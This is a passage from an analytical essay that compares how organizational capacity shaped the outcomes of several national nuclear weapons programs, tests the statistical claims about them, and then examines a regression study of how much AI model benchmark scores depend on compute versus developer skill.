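Gaddafi had dismantled most of Libya's state institutions in the 1970s, and the regime could not educate enough scientists and engineers. It hired foreigners, including many Egyptians, some of whom went on strike during Libya's 1977 conflict with Egypt and apparently won better conditions. Good Authority recounts that some Libyan employees stayed away from work because of the commute, and others because they had taken second jobs to supplement their meager salaries. The regime could not simply fire them, partly because it had so few people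 to replace them.

Hymans's theory does not predict this kind of failure, because senior leaders interfered little. Braut-Hegghammer's theory fits better. Libyan officials believed they were only five years from a bomb, according to a seminar report by VCDNP (2017), a nonproliferation research center in Vienna.

Poor organization limited Libya's nuclear program, and a shortage of scientists probably did too. Libya had money but spent it on the wrong things, buying expensive machines while paying its own staff so badly that they needed second jobs. Hymans notes that there are few genuine nuclear experts on the international market, and that researchers from the former Soviet Union much preferred Western institutions to working for dictators.

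Libya may also have had only a weak desire for a bomb. Montgomery says the program may have been partly a bargaining chip. According to the VCDNP report, Braut-Hegghammer considers low priority the main reason both the Iraqi and Libyan programs failed, although her own articles put more weight on weak institutions. The leaders of both countries fought wars with their neighbors in the 1980s, faced threats to their rule at home, and had to choose between projects once their oil revenue began to fall.

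Hymans's point that leaders lose interest in failing programs may well apply to Gaddafi, who had seen almost no results in thirty years. It applies less well to Saddam, who put his program at risk by invading Kuwait just when, according to Braut-Hegghammer, it had begun to improve.

### China

China was much poorer than Iraq or Libya, and its nuclear project continued through a famine. It still tested a bomb in 1964, after about five years by Hibbs's count. Soviet help in the 1950s could explain the speed, but *Proliferation Implications of Civil Nuclear Cooperation* (Hymans 2011) cites a detailed study by Liu Yanqiong and Liu Jifeng that found the help was less important than many have claimed, because Soviet technicians held back much of what they knew.

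Hymans gives much of the credit to General Nie Rongzhen, a gifted manager and skilled political survivor who found ways to protect the scientists from interference. Hibbs adds that Nie was free to draw on the scientists' nationalism and professional pride. Mao's enthusiasm brought the project high priority but also disruptive interventions.

Hymans credits the good periods of China's nuclear program to the more rule-bound party faction, which centered on President Liu Shaoqi. The program struggled when Mao's faction was stronger, and it nearly failed during the Cultural Revolution, the campaign against the party establishment that Mao began in 1966.

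Comparing periods within China is more convincing than comparing China with Iraq, because many of the same scientists worked on the project throughout and relied on much the same industry. But the Cultural Revolution also disrupted schools, factories and transport, so politicians' treatment of scientists cannot explain all of the program's troubles in those years.

Kampani reads the Chinese case differently from Hymans. Politicians interfered more in Mao's China than in Saddam's Iraq, yet China got the bomb, which Kampani attributes to greater scientific professionalism in the Chinese project. Hymans can point to China's early failure to build submarine-launched missiles, a project that Mao's politics severely disrupted. But Kampani notes that this project took nearly two decades even after Mao, when China had strong institutions and easier access to foreign technology, so something else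 must have slowed it down, perhaps the difficulty of the task.

China's nuclear success would have been hard to forecast. An analyst in the 1950s who ranked countries by wealth or quality of government would have put China near the bottom. The advantage Hymans stresses, an excellent manager with enough freedom to work, does not appear in national statistics.

### Yugoslavia

Yugoslavia's program started well. Norway's nuclear chief visited in 1952, admired the scientists, and thought they lacked only money. The nuclear budget then rose every year until 1961. Because Yugoslavia stood between the two sides in the Cold War, both courted it. Under Atoms for Peace, a set of programs for sharing civilian nuclear technology, it received three research reactors, sensitive fuel technology and training abroad. In 1964 a US government estimate listed it as one of only eleven countries that could make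 nuclear weapons or would soon be able to.

Then its scientists left. Hymans explains this using the economist Albert Hirschman's idea that unhappy members of an organization can stay loyal, complain or leave. Foreign contacts made loyalty a greater sacrifice, because scientists with international reputations could not publish secret weapons work. They also made complaining safer, because colleagues abroad would notice if the regime punished a critic, and leaving easier, because Western institutions already knew whom they wanted to hire.

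Ivan Supek, who founded the nuclear institute in Zagreb, objected to weapons work. He steered the institute toward theoretical physics to keep it out of such work, and used his fame abroad as protection. He lost the directorship in 1958 but kept a seat on the national nuclear commission's scientific council, where he argued against the regime's plans until 1962.

Yugoslavia sent 440 scientists abroad for training during the 1950s. Most came back, but many of the best did not. Jovan Jovanovich, a physicist who moved to North America in 1955, had wanted to return but noticed that people who did rarely got leading jobs. By 1961, six of the seven men who had led the three main institutes in their first decade had resigned, mostly after political infighting, and four had left the country.

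These departures led others to leave. At the institute in Ljubljana, a non-scientist became director and would not even let the physicist Bogdan Povh attend foreign conferences. Povh had never considered emigrating, but he went to Germany on a tourist visa in 1962 and later directed a Max Planck Institute there. The loss of senior people also affected purchasing. A French visitor to the largest institute, at Vinča near Belgrade, observed in 1961 that it bought whatever was newest without a coherent plan.

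In 1966 the Yugoslav government cut the nuclear program's funding in half, and scientists began leaving in large numbers. Two years later, a fifth of the scientists formally employed at Vinča were working abroad. After India's nuclear test in 1974, President Josip Broz Tito ordered his scientists to build a bomb. Ivo Slaus, a physicist who attended the meeting, thought the order was either megalomania or, more likely, a bluff. Less than a month later he left for a research post in Washington. The project had made essentially no progress when Tito died in 1980.

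Hymans argues that poor management was the main reason for the failure and that emigration accelerated it. The timing partly supports this, because most senior people resigned before the budget cut, so lack of money does not explain why they left. However, Hymans accepts that the young scientists of the 1950s stayed abroad mainly because the West offered better research and a better life, so good management at home might not have brought them back. Tito's support also seems to have weakened well before 1966, since an order that apparently came from him stopped talks about an important reactor in 1961.

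Kampani objects that emigration and bad government are different explanations. Fuhrmann doubts that the Yugoslav experience is typical, because India, which scored about the same on Hymans's index of government capacity, clearly benefited from foreign help. Hymans replies that India in the 1960s and 1970s had unusually strong professional institutions for a developing country.

Yugoslavia is probably the most relevant of these cases for governments that want frontier AI, because they too can buy hardware and pay for training abroad, then lose the few people able to use both.

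### Pakistan and the Khan network

Pakistan's program succeeded although it was slow and bitterly divided. A. Q. Khan ran one laboratory, and his rival Munir Ahmad Khan headed the Pakistan Atomic Energy Commission from 1972 to 1991. According to the Arms Control Association's review of *Eating Grass*, a history of the program, the two organizations worked on different bomb materials and missiles. They also fought over which would lead the 1998 nuclear tests.

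The MIT researcher Scott Kemp estimates that Khan's stolen centrifuge design took six years, against two for simpler home-grown machines. Montgomery gives several reasons for the delay. Pakistani industry could not make the complicated parts, so the program depended on foreign suppliers. Switching to Khan's design also meant changing all the existing enrichment plans, and almost nobody supervised Khan.

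Kemp's figures also count somewhat against theories that emphasize tacit knowledge. If countries typically built a simple centrifuge in two years without foreign plans, know-how was not much of a barrier to building one. Pakistan struggled because it tried to copy a machine that was too advanced for its industry. According to MIT News, Kemp's study of the centrifuge's history suggests that controlling access to sensitive technology may not be working.

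Mansoor Ahmed's *Pakistan's Pathway to the Bomb* gives the stolen plans a smaller role, according to a review of the book. Ahmed argues that the commission had settled on centrifuges before A. Q. Khan offered his help in September 1974. Khan's information gave the Pakistanis confidence and a list of what to buy, but he looked down on domestic production, which was central to the commission's approach. He also used his direct access to the country's leader, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, to spread the story that he had rescued a failing project.

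Unlike Libya, the commission managed to plan ahead. In 1975 its chairman saw that suppliers were tightening restrictions after India's test, and he ordered his staff to stockpile all the materials and equipment they needed within two years. But Ahmed's account draws heavily on the chairman's personal papers, so it may be too favorable to him.

Joshua Pollack, editor of *The Nonproliferation Review*, writes that Ahmed shows Pakistan's program succeeded in spite of intrigue and intense personal rivalries. This is evidence against any theory that infighting is enough to make a program fail. Iraq's program also had plenty of infighting, but Pakistan had a strong and lasting motive after India defeated it in 1971 and tested a nuclear device in 1974, and no war ended its program halfway. The rivalry may even have helped in one way, because two organizations were pursuing different bomb materials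 and Pakistan had a second chance if one of them failed.

Khan's customers got very different results. Khan said that the Iranians and Libyans lacked the infrastructure, trained staff and know-how to use what he sold them. North Korea chose a better design and quickly began making the parts at home, probably by 2009. Its first nuclear test, in 2006, did not depend on Khan's technology. The buyer's abilities clearly mattered, but Hymans classes North Korea as neo-patrimonial, so the type of state does not explain why it did better than Libya.

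### Whether interference explains the outcomes

Across the five cases, the programs that suffered most from political interference were not the ones that did worst, which suggests that interference was not the main cause of failure.

| Program | Interference from the top | Outcome | Main rival explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | Little from 1981 to 1987, then heavy | No bomb when war ended the program in 1991 | Slower technical route, weak industry, the war |
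| Libya | Little | No bomb after three decades | Too few scientists, weak motivation |
| China | Heavy at times, but Nie blocked some of it | Test in 1964 | Soviet help, high priority |
| Yugoslavia | Heavy | No bomb | Better careers abroad, Tito's fading interest |
| Pakistan | Little supervision of A. Q. Khan | Bomb, with tests in 1998 | Fear of India |

Kampani concludes that a neo-patrimonial state is a "necessary but insufficient condition for program failure". Kampani thinks success depends on professional management inside the project and on the country's scientific and industrial base. Hymans accepts this phrase about failure as a good summary of the book, because exceptional people can offset the tendencies that institutions create, as Nie did, or worsen them, as Kamil did.

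This version of the theory is more realistic, but it predicts less. A neo-patrimonial state can succeed or fail depending on who runs the project, so a forecaster has to tell a Nie from a Kamil before the results are in. That may be possible from inside a program. Jafar's colleagues knew in 1987 that they would miss the 1990 deadline, Libya's laboratories were visibly empty, and most of Yugoslavia's senior nuclear scientists had resigned 13 years before Tito ordered a bomb. Outsiders could most easily have seen the resignations. The same is true of AI labs, where departures of senior researchers often make the news.

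Hymans's claim that bad institutions are necessary for failure is harder to check with these cases. All five states had neo-patrimonial tendencies by the index Hymans uses, so the cases provide no evidence about how often well-governed states fail.

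## Statistics on nuclear weapons programs

Measuring how often well-governed states fail to build a bomb requires a list of every serious attempt. Hymans lists 17. A statistical test on so few programs can show whether results got worse over time, but it provides little evidence about why. Larger studies cover nearly every country, but they focus mostly on which states seek the bomb and provide less evidence about which of them succeed.

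### The slowdown

Hymans counts a program as starting when a state's leaders decide to pursue a bomb, which leaves out states that only explored the idea, such as Sweden and Switzerland. A program succeeds when it first sets off a nuclear explosion or, in rare cases, when the state puts untested weapons into service. It fails when the state gives up the goal, whatever the reason.

| Outcome | Started before 1970 (years taken) | Started since 1970 (years taken) |
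|---|---|---|
| Bomb | United States 3, Soviet Union 4, Britain 6, France 6, China 9, Israel 15, India 10 | Pakistan 18, South Africa 5, North Korea 29 |
| Abandoned | None | Libya 33, South Korea 8, Yugoslavia 13, Brazil 12, Iraq 9, Syria 6 |
| Undecided when Hymans wrote | None | Iran |

An exact test shows how easily chance could produce this pattern. Leave Iran out, and suppose that the six failures fall at random among the other 16 programs. There are 8,008 ways to choose six programs out of 16, and in only 84 of them do all six come from the nine later programs:

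C(9,6) / C(16,6) = 84 / 8,008 ≈ 0.01

If early and late programs were equally likely to fail, a gap this large in this direction would appear about once in a hundred tries.

Hymans dates the start of Iran's program to 1985. *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation* (Hymans, 2013) described the outcome as still uncertain and reported that Israeli intelligence thought Iran could have a bomb in 2015 or 2016 at the earliest. Iran had not tested one by June 2025, when Israel and the United States bombed its enrichment sites. American intelligence agencies judged in 2007 that Iran had stopped its organized weapons work in 2003. Counting Iran as a failure lowers the probability to 0.006, and counting it as an eventual success raises the probability to 0.017, so the result doesn't depend on how Iran's program ends.

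The evidence that successful programs became slower is weaker. The later average of 17 years comes from only three programs, and one of them, South Africa's, was faster than Britain's. Randomly shuffling the times of all ten successful programs would make the later three rank at least this slow about 12% of the time.

### How much depends on the list

Hymans mostly relies on a list by the political scientists Sonali Singh and Christopher Way. He removed Argentina from it because he found in his own research that the country never had a weapons project. He added Syria and counted Yugoslavia's 1974 project as a real attempt. He also dated North Korea's success to 2009 because he considers its 2006 test a failure.

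Other lists of program dates show the same basic trends, as Hymans writes, but much less clearly. *Making it Personal* (Way and Weeks 2012) includes two of them, an updated version of Singh and Way's list and one by Dong-Joon Jo and Erik Gartzke. Here is the same exact test on all three lists, again without Iran and with the United States counted as an early success.

| List | Successes before 1970 | Successes since 1970 | Probability of a gap at least this large by chance |
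|---|---|---|---|
| Hymans | 7 of 7 | 3 of 9 | 0.01 |
| Jo and Gartzke | 7 of 9 | 3 of 9 | 0.08 |
| Singh and Way, updated | 7 of 10 | 3 of 8 | 0.18 |

The updated Singh and Way list includes Australia, Egypt and Taiwan, three early failures that Hymans leaves out. Jo and Gartzke include Sweden and an earlier Yugoslav program. Later programs did worse than early ones on all three lists, but only Hymans's list has a perfect early record to explain.

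Hymans could fairly object that some of these states never committed to building a bomb. He counts Sweden and Taiwan among those that made only tentative efforts. But a program's outcome can affect how researchers classify it. Hymans suspects that Singh and Way downgraded Yugoslavia's 1974 project to exploration "because it never amounted to anything". If researchers have treated early failures the same way, the early success rate was lower than it appears.

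The size of the slowdown also depends on how programs are dated. Hymans dates India's success to its 1974 test of a "peaceful" nuclear explosive, ten years after the program started. The updated Singh and Way list has India acquiring weapons in 1988, after 24 years. Using the list's dates, but Hymans's three years for the United States, the early successes took about 9 years on average and the later ones about 15, a smaller slowdown than Hymans reports.

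The American Academy of Arts and Sciences (2023) uses a wider definition and counts more than thirty states that started weapons programs, ten of which acquired the bomb. Hymans's narrower list is probably better for judging how hard it is to build a bomb, because states that hardly tried provide little evidence of difficulty. But with a shorter list, the result depends more on each doubtful case.

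### What else changed around 1970

If the slowdown is real, management is only one of several possible causes. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which most states promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, took effect in 1970, and suppliers tightened their export controls after India's 1974 test. Most later programs were in developing countries, which tended to have weaker industry. Some of these countries may also have wanted the bomb less, and a few had their facilities bombed. A before-and-after comparison can't separate these causes, and six failures are far too few for a regression to do so.

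Hymans disputes several of these rival explanations. He argues that the slowdown began in the 1970s, whereas inspections and export bans were weak until the early 1990s, and inspectors missed Iraq's huge program entirely. In a note, he uses the same timing to argue against the idea that programs slowed because the United States could threaten preventive war more easily after the Cold War. He also doesn't think money explains the failures. States that built the bomb had an average income per head of $3,773 when they started, in 1990 dollars, compared with $5,520 for those that failed. The choice of bomb material doesn't explain much either, because apart from the United States, six states first succeeded with plutonium and three with enriched uranium.

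The income figures are a weak answer to the point about industry. Oil made Libya rich without giving it many factories, while China was poor but large enough to put many engineers on one project. The argument about inspections is better, but it applies only to states that pursued nuclear weapons despite the treaty.

The treaty may also have changed which states tried to build a bomb. If ten states try and only the five well-run ones succeed, the success rate is 50%. If a treaty and a powerful ally persuade those five not to try, the rate falls to zero, although no program is any worse than before. This may be roughly what happened. Michael Chase, another reviewer in the McAllister and colleagues roundtable, infers from Hymans's research that American allies such as Japan and South Korea would be among the most likely to succeed if they tried to build a bomb. In that case, the success rate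 fell because the treaty and alliances kept out states with the organizational capacity to succeed.

National AI projects could mislead forecasters in the same way. If well-run countries mostly rent foreign models, the countries that build their own may be worse than average at it, and their failures would make the task look harder than it is.

Military force accounts for some of the failures. War ended Iraq's program after nine years, and Hymans dates the end of Syria's to 2007, when Israel bombed its suspected reactor. Excluding these two, three of the seven later programs succeeded, and the chance probability rises from 0.01 to 0.035. South Korea, which depended on American protection, gave up after eight years, less time than China, India or Israel needed to succeed. Excluding it too raises the probability to 0.07. Removing enough failures would eventually eliminate the slowdown, and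 a better-run Iraqi program might have finished before the war. But running out of time does not show that a program could never have worked.

Lisa Langdon Koch, a political scientist who studies nuclear decisions, also emphasizes changes over time. According to the podcast New Books in National Security, a later book by Koch identifies three eras in which international conditions constrained or freed states that were developing nuclear weapons. If that is right, differences between programs from different eras partly reflect those conditions.

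Matthew Fuhrmann's objection that Hymans dismisses political will too quickly applies to failures as well. Brazil's program may have been inefficient partly because Brazil had less and less need for a bomb. Hymans replies that his list includes only states that had committed themselves, which removes much of the difference in motives. He admits that their commitment still varied but says the effects were mixed. He also notes that the Indian and Israeli programs, like the French one, moved forward while their leaders had doubts. These three cases show that a program can succeed without a determined leader, but Fuhrmann's objection requires only that determination makes a difference on average, which the cases don't rule out.

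### Hymans's index of government capacity

Hymans tests his own explanation with an index of government capacity, which stands in for how legal-rational a state is. In his book, he reports a correlation of 0.77 between this index and the efficiency of nuclear programs. In the roundtable he corrects it to −0.57, with the minus sign presumably meaning that more capable governments needed fewer years. The correction lowers the share of the variation that the index accounts for, which is the square of the correlation, from about 59% to about 32%. Hymans says the relationship is still strongly significant, though he puts little weight on such a crude index.

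The index predicts a program's speed better than its success. It runs from −1 to 2, and Fuhrmann counts ten programs in states that scored 0.5 or less, which leaves seven in states that scored higher. Excluding Iran, six of the seven programs in high-scoring states succeeded, compared with four of the nine in low-scoring states. A gap that large would appear by chance about 12% of the time.

Splitting the programs by period makes the gap look even weaker. Before 1970, every program in both groups succeeded. Since then, one of the two high-scoring states and two of the seven low-scoring ones have succeeded. So once the period is known, a state's score adds very little to a forecast of whether it will succeed.

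Among the early successes, high-scoring states took about 7 years on average, while the two low scorers, China and India, took 9 and 10. Among the later ones, South Africa scored high and took 5 years, while Pakistan and North Korea scored low and took 18 and 29. These groups are very small, but the pattern is what Hymans would expect. It fits better with the claim that badly governed states are slow than with the claim that they never succeed.

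Fuhrmann's counterexamples, the modest score of the United States and the successes of the Soviet Union and China, are still a problem for the index. Hymans explains the Soviet and Chinese successes by looking inside the two governments, which is reasonable for a historian but means no longer using the index as a test.

India shows how much one such judgment can matter. It is in the low-scoring group, although Hymans credits it with strong institutions. If India alone moved to the high-scoring group, seven of the eight high scorers would have succeeded, compared with three of the eight low scorers, and the probability of a gap at least that large arising by chance would fall from 12% to 6%. India had already succeeded when Hymans classified it. Even an honest researcher can make a weak finding look strong by making two or three such decisions after seeing the results.

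### Foreign help

Alexander Montgomery's chapter *Stop Helping Me* tries to improve on this index by combining parts of Polity IV, a dataset that rates how countries choose and constrain their rulers, into a measure of neo-patrimonialism. Hymans calls this an important advance, though he would prefer more direct and less subjective measures. Constraints on a ruler are still only an indirect indicator of what happens in a laboratory.

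Montgomery used a large sample to test statistically whether foreign nuclear assistance speeds up weapons programs. Hymans reports that the results support his own view that poorly managed programs benefit far less from foreign help than well-managed ones and may even end up worse off.

Fuhrmann reached a very different conclusion in *Spreading Temptation* (2009), which uses more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received peaceful nuclear assistance were more likely to start a weapons program and more likely to build a bomb, especially if they also faced security threats.

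Both results could be true, because help can lead more states to try without making their programs more efficient. If assistance raised the share of states that try from 5% to 20% but cut their chance of success from 60% to 30%, the share that ends up with a bomb would still double, from 3% to 6%. Suppliers may also prefer to sign agreements with countries that already have good scientists, and some of those countries would have done well without help.

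Fuhrmann would be convinced that assistance can backfire if, in most of the ten low-scoring states, either a lot of assistance had delayed the program by drawing scientists abroad or the program had run better when it received less. He thinks Yugoslavia is the only clear example, and that Iraq, Iran, Libya, North Korea and Syria would probably have done better with more foreign training. Hymans calls this a straw man, since he claims only that badly run programs gain less from help and are sometimes harmed by it. That claim is more plausible, but Yugoslavia alone can't establish it, so the evidence for it depends heavily on Montgomery's tests.

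### Which states try, and which speed up

Way and Weeks study which kinds of government pursue nuclear weapons. Their data cover up to 188 countries from 1946 to 2009, and they drop a country once it has the bomb. For the years up to 1999, they measure personalist rule with eight questions, such as whether the leader personally controls the security forces and whether getting high office depends on the leader's favor. For later years, they use another researcher's update of an existing regime classification.

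Personalist dictatorships were pursuing nuclear weapons in 7% of the years in which they existed, compared with 2.1% for all other governments, based on Singh and Way's dates for nuclear programs. After accounting for land borders, military capability and income, and excluding countries with very small economies, their odds of pursuing nuclear weapons were about five times those of other governments. The odds were about six times as high using Jo and Gartzke's dates.

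These figures partly reflect how slowly programs moved, because Libya's 33 years of failure count for much more than France's six years of success. To address this problem, Way and Weeks ran a second analysis, in which a country drops out as soon as it starts a program. Personalist dictatorships were then roughly two and a half to three times as likely as other governments to start one in a given year. The analysis includes only 15 or 17 starts, depending on the dates used, and some results miss the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. Way and Weeks (2014) kept the main conclusion in the published article.

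Way and Weeks expect personalist dictators to be inefficient at building bombs, but they don't test this, and none of the evidence above shows it. Their category also differs from Hymans's, because one person can dominate a state that still has a highly developed bureaucracy. Their example is Stalin's Soviet Union, which took four years to build a bomb. Still, their result gives a reason to expect that the states most eager for a bomb will often be badly placed to build one.

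Way and Weeks also explain why adding more controls can make a study worse. Personalist dictators get into more military disputes, so a study that holds disputes constant removes part of the effect of personalist rule. They compare this to estimating how education affects earnings while holding occupation constant, even though education helps many people get into better-paid occupations. Studies of organizational capacity have the same problem if they hold money constant, because well-run organizations are better at raising it.

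Koch (2014), in *Explaining the Path and Pace of Nuclear Weapons Programs*, statistically models when governments decide to speed up their programs. Governments were less likely to do so when civilian control over the military was weaker, and more likely when their nuclear agencies were more independent. The second finding seems consistent with Hymans's view that scientists should control their own work, but it could also mean that independent agencies are better at lobbying for their programs.

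In a later article, Koch argues that military regimes usually prefer to spend on conventional forces, even when they face external threats. Few have seriously pursued nuclear weapons, and only Pakistan's succeeded, with a program that a civilian leader had started. Brazil, which is on Hymans's list, was under military rule when its program began, so its failure may reflect its generals' spending priorities as well as how the program was managed.

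A government's decision to speed up a program does not necessarily speed it up. Koch's timeline for Pakistan lists decisions to accelerate in 1975 and 1977, but the country did not produce highly enriched uranium until 1983. Iraq also decided to accelerate in 1990, and its crash program produced nothing. Similarly, a government's announcement that it will double its AI budget shows what the government wants, but not yet what its engineers can do.

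## Statistics on AI models: computing power against developer skill

Researchers have much better data on AI models than on nuclear weapons programs. There are hundreds of models, many have been scored on the same tests, and outsiders can estimate the computing power used to train each one. Mertens and colleagues used 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025 to work out how much of the difference in test scores comes from computing power and how much from the developer.

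The best-known result from statistical studies of AI models is that compute explains 80–90% of the performance of the best models. This figure mostly reflects how fast training compute grew over two years. Leading companies at any one date differ much less in compute than that, so organizational capacity may matter more than the figure suggests.

### How the regression works

The study builds on scaling laws, which describe how a model's errors fall as its training compute grows. It measures performance with MMLU-Pro, a test of difficult multiple-choice questions from many subjects, and adjusts the scores for lucky guesses. Because no score can exceed 100%, a model at 95% has less room to improve than a model at 50%. Mertens and colleagues therefore write each score y as a fraction, convert it into log-odds, which are the natural logarithm of y / (1 − y), and fit this equation:

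ln(yᵢ / (1 − yᵢ)) = β₀ + β_c log₁₀(cᵢ) + δₜ + νⱼ + εᵢ

- β₀ is a constant that sets the starting level.
- cᵢ is the training compute of model i, which the study estimates as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. β_c is the gain in log-odds from ten times as much compute.
- δₜ is the same for every model from one of three release periods. It stands for better methods that all developers share.
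- νⱼ is the developer effect. Ten major developers have one each, and the rest form three groups by the average compute of their models. The group with the least compute is the baseline for comparison.
- εᵢ is whatever remains, including anything unusual about the single model and any errors in the data.

The estimate of β_c, the increase in a score's log-odds from ten times as much compute, is 0.79. Such an increase in compute raises a score of 50%, which has log-odds of 0, to 69%, or about 2.2 right answers for every wrong one. It raises a score of 90% only to 95%.

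Dividing any of the other effects by β_c and raising 10 to the result gives the equivalent multiple of compute. In the study, Microsoft's developer effect is 1.41, so a small developer would need about 60.5 times as much compute as Microsoft to get the same score. Shared progress between the first period and the last had the same effect as using 7.5 times as much compute.

### What compute and developers explain

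The effects of compute and developer are hard to separate because some companies mostly train large models. Any explanatory power the two share is attributed to whichever enters the calculation first. A Shapley decomposition averages each factor's contribution over every possible order. Suppose compute alone explained 40% of the differences in scores, the developer alone 25%, and both together 50%. Compute would add 40 percentage points if it came first and 25 if it came second, so its share would be 32.5%. The developer's share would be the other 17.5%.

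In the full sample, compute explains 32% of the differences in performance, developers 14% and shared progress about 7%. The remaining 47% is specific to individual models. Among the 122 models from major developers, compute's share rises to 45%. Depending on the sample, developers explain 14–34% of the differences, and 32–47% is specific to individual models.

Compute efficiency varies widely, even among models from the same developer. After accounting for developer and release period, a model at the 90th percentile uses compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th. Some of this gap probably comes from errors in the compute estimates, and some from models that specialize in tasks other than MMLU-Pro. Even so, knowing who trained a model doesn't help much in predicting its efficiency.

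The figure of 80–90% comes from a separate calculation, which splits up the score of each top model separately. Compute accounted for 77% of the score of Meta's Llama 2 70B, the best model of the first period, and 88% of the score of OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the best of the last. These percentages depend on where one starts counting compute, because a logarithmic scale has no natural zero. Changes from one model to the next are easier to interpret. The table shows these changes in log-odds for the top models and for the smallest models from major developers that scored at least 15%.

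| Source of the change | Top models: Llama 2 70B (30.2%) to GPT-4.5 (84.6%) | Smallest models above 15%: Google's Flan-UL2 (16.6%) to Nvidia's Minitron 4B (18.0%) |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Single model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total, as reported | +2.5 | +0.1 |

By the study's estimates, GPT-4.5 took about 5,000 times as much compute as Llama 2 70B. That increase alone would have raised the score by more than the actual gain. Among the small models, the compute needed to pass 15% fell 50-fold, and shared progress and the developer contributed about equally to the drop. Developer skill seems to matter more for making small models good than for making the best model.

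On the logarithmic scale that matters for scores, a 60-fold efficiency advantage is about half as large as 5,000-fold growth. The base-10 logarithms are 1.78 and 3.70.

The leading developers' compute also differs by far less than 5,000-fold. At the end of 2025, OpenAI used about 2.8 times as much computing capacity as xAI. If their training runs differed by the same ratio, the regression would give OpenAI a lead of 0.36 in log-odds, or 59% against 50%, and xAI could close that gap by using its compute 2.8 times as efficiently. Compute can therefore explain nearly all of the frontier's growth while skill explains much of the ranking among labs that can afford a large cluster. No developer effect in the study is large enough to make up for having only a thousandth of the leaders' compute.

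### Whether the developer effect measures organizational capacity

The ranking of developers is odd. Microsoft and Nvidia come first, with compute factors of about 60. OpenAI's factor is about 10 and Anthropic's about 9. DeepSeek, which became famous for training good models cheaply, comes last among the ten major developers, with 2.3.

The estimates for the frontier labs are very uncertain. OpenAI's developer effect is 0.81 with a standard error of 0.69, so a rough 95% range for its compute factor runs from 0.2 (a fifth as efficient as a small developer) to about 550. The estimates for Anthropic and xAI are similarly imprecise, so the study can't rank these labs.

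The estimates also vary greatly with model size. In the half of the major developers' models that used the most compute, Microsoft's advantage over DeepSeek shrinks from 26-fold to 1.3-fold. Nvidia falls from first place to last, more than 20,000 times less efficient than the next developer. No plausible difference in skill is that large, so one or two unusual models must have caused the result. In the same half, xAI ranks first and Meta second to last, which resembles their positions in the March 2026 ratings, but the compute figures for xAI's models are mostly guesses.

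Microsoft's score may be high because it released mainly its small Phi models, which it trained partly on text generated by larger models. The compute used for those larger models doesn't count toward Phi's total. Developers can also tune small models to do well on particular tests, which raises the developer effect without making the models much more useful.

The study's compute figures can leave out much of the compute that went into a model, as with Nvidia's Minitron 4B. Nvidia made it by cutting down a larger model and then using distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. The distillation used 94 billion tokens, which the study's formula converts to 10^21.4 operations. This is exactly the figure the study uses for Minitron, so the larger model's training isn't included. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) avoids this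 problem by excluding distilled models from its estimate of algorithmic progress.

For DeepSeek, the error seems to be in the opposite direction. DeepSeek V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, which at six operations per active parameter per token comes to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. The study's figure of 10^25.8 is 18 times too high and matches what the formula gives with all 671 billion parameters. Correcting every DeepSeek model by that much would raise the company's compute factor from 2.3 to about 41, although some of its models need no correction.

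This apparent mistake also makes the study's main check on its results much less reassuring than it looks. The compute figures for large closed models such as GPT-4.5 come from LifeArchitect.ai, a website that publishes estimates, so Mertens and colleagues reran the analysis without those models. The top model is then DeepSeek V3, which scores 73.2%. That is about 1.8 higher in log-odds than Llama 2 70B's 30.2%, and they attribute 1.5 of the difference to compute. With the lower compute figure for V3, compute would account for only about 0.5. This estimate is rough because a full correction would also change the regression's other estimates.

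The main result also depends on a single guess, the study's figure of 10^27.6 operations for GPT-4.5. If the true figure were ten times lower and the rest of the regression stayed the same, compute's contribution to the frontier's growth would fall from 2.9 to 2.1, and the model's own effect would rise from −1.3 to −0.5. Compute would still be the largest factor, but frontier compute would have grown 500-fold instead of 5,000-fold.

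Another problem is that most of the 809 models were not trained separately from scratch. Many developers fine-tune someone else's model, which means adjusting it with a little further training. On Hugging Face's public leaderboard, the study's main source, 770 entries come from 211 base models. The study assigns each fine-tuned model the training tokens of its base model, so a small company that has never organized a large training run can be listed with Meta's compute.

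The data exclude developers that failed completely, such as any national project that spent a billion dollars and released nothing. They also exclude the abandoned runs of successful labs. Hymans's list of nuclear programs includes failures, though it has many problems. If poor organization mainly stops developers from finishing a model, this regression would miss most of its effect.

The regression counts some organizational skill as compute. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that engineers have to work hard to keep chips busy as clusters grow, and that from outside this work looks like growth in compute with no progress in methods. For example, Meta's engineers saved training time on 100,000 GPUs, but the regression would attribute that gain to compute and leave Meta's developer effect unchanged.

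Finally, the regression gives each developer a single effect for the whole period, although labs get better and worse. In a November 2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a thread of short posts, the blogger nostalgebraist notes that OpenAI's progress on a general capability index roughly doubled in speed in 2024, and Anthropic's only in late 2025. The blogger suggests that both labs sped up by adopting large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, and that Anthropic did so later. If so, labs differ partly in how quickly they adopt new methods, which is close to absorptive capacity. The regression would attribute most of such a change to the single-model term, as Mertens and colleagues acknowledge.

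A high developer effect is therefore weak evidence that a lab is well run, because the measure misses important parts of organizational capacity and partly reflects borrowed compute or practice on the test.

### Why Anthropic gives algorithms more credit

Anthropic's account of recent progress seems to contradict the study. Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in model capabilities in recent years, which would explain why most of Anthropic's 2026 models needed fewer than 10²⁶ operations. According to the Chinese news report *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026), Kaplan thinks a developer might stay at the frontier in future without exceeding 10²⁶ operations in any single run.

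In the regression, a model trained with 10²⁶ operations but otherwise like GPT-4.5 would score about 61% on MMLU-Pro, far below GPT-4.5's 84.6%. Yet some 2026 Claude models below that limit advanced the frontier. Either the estimate for GPT-4.5 is far too high, or methods have improved very quickly since the end of the study's data, or quite possibly both.

Anthropic benefits from looking efficient, and outsiders can't check its compute figures. But the disclosure also has a downside for the company. IT之家 reports that Anthropic wants regulators to lower their threshold to 10²⁵ operations, and that co-founder Sam McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most other developers.

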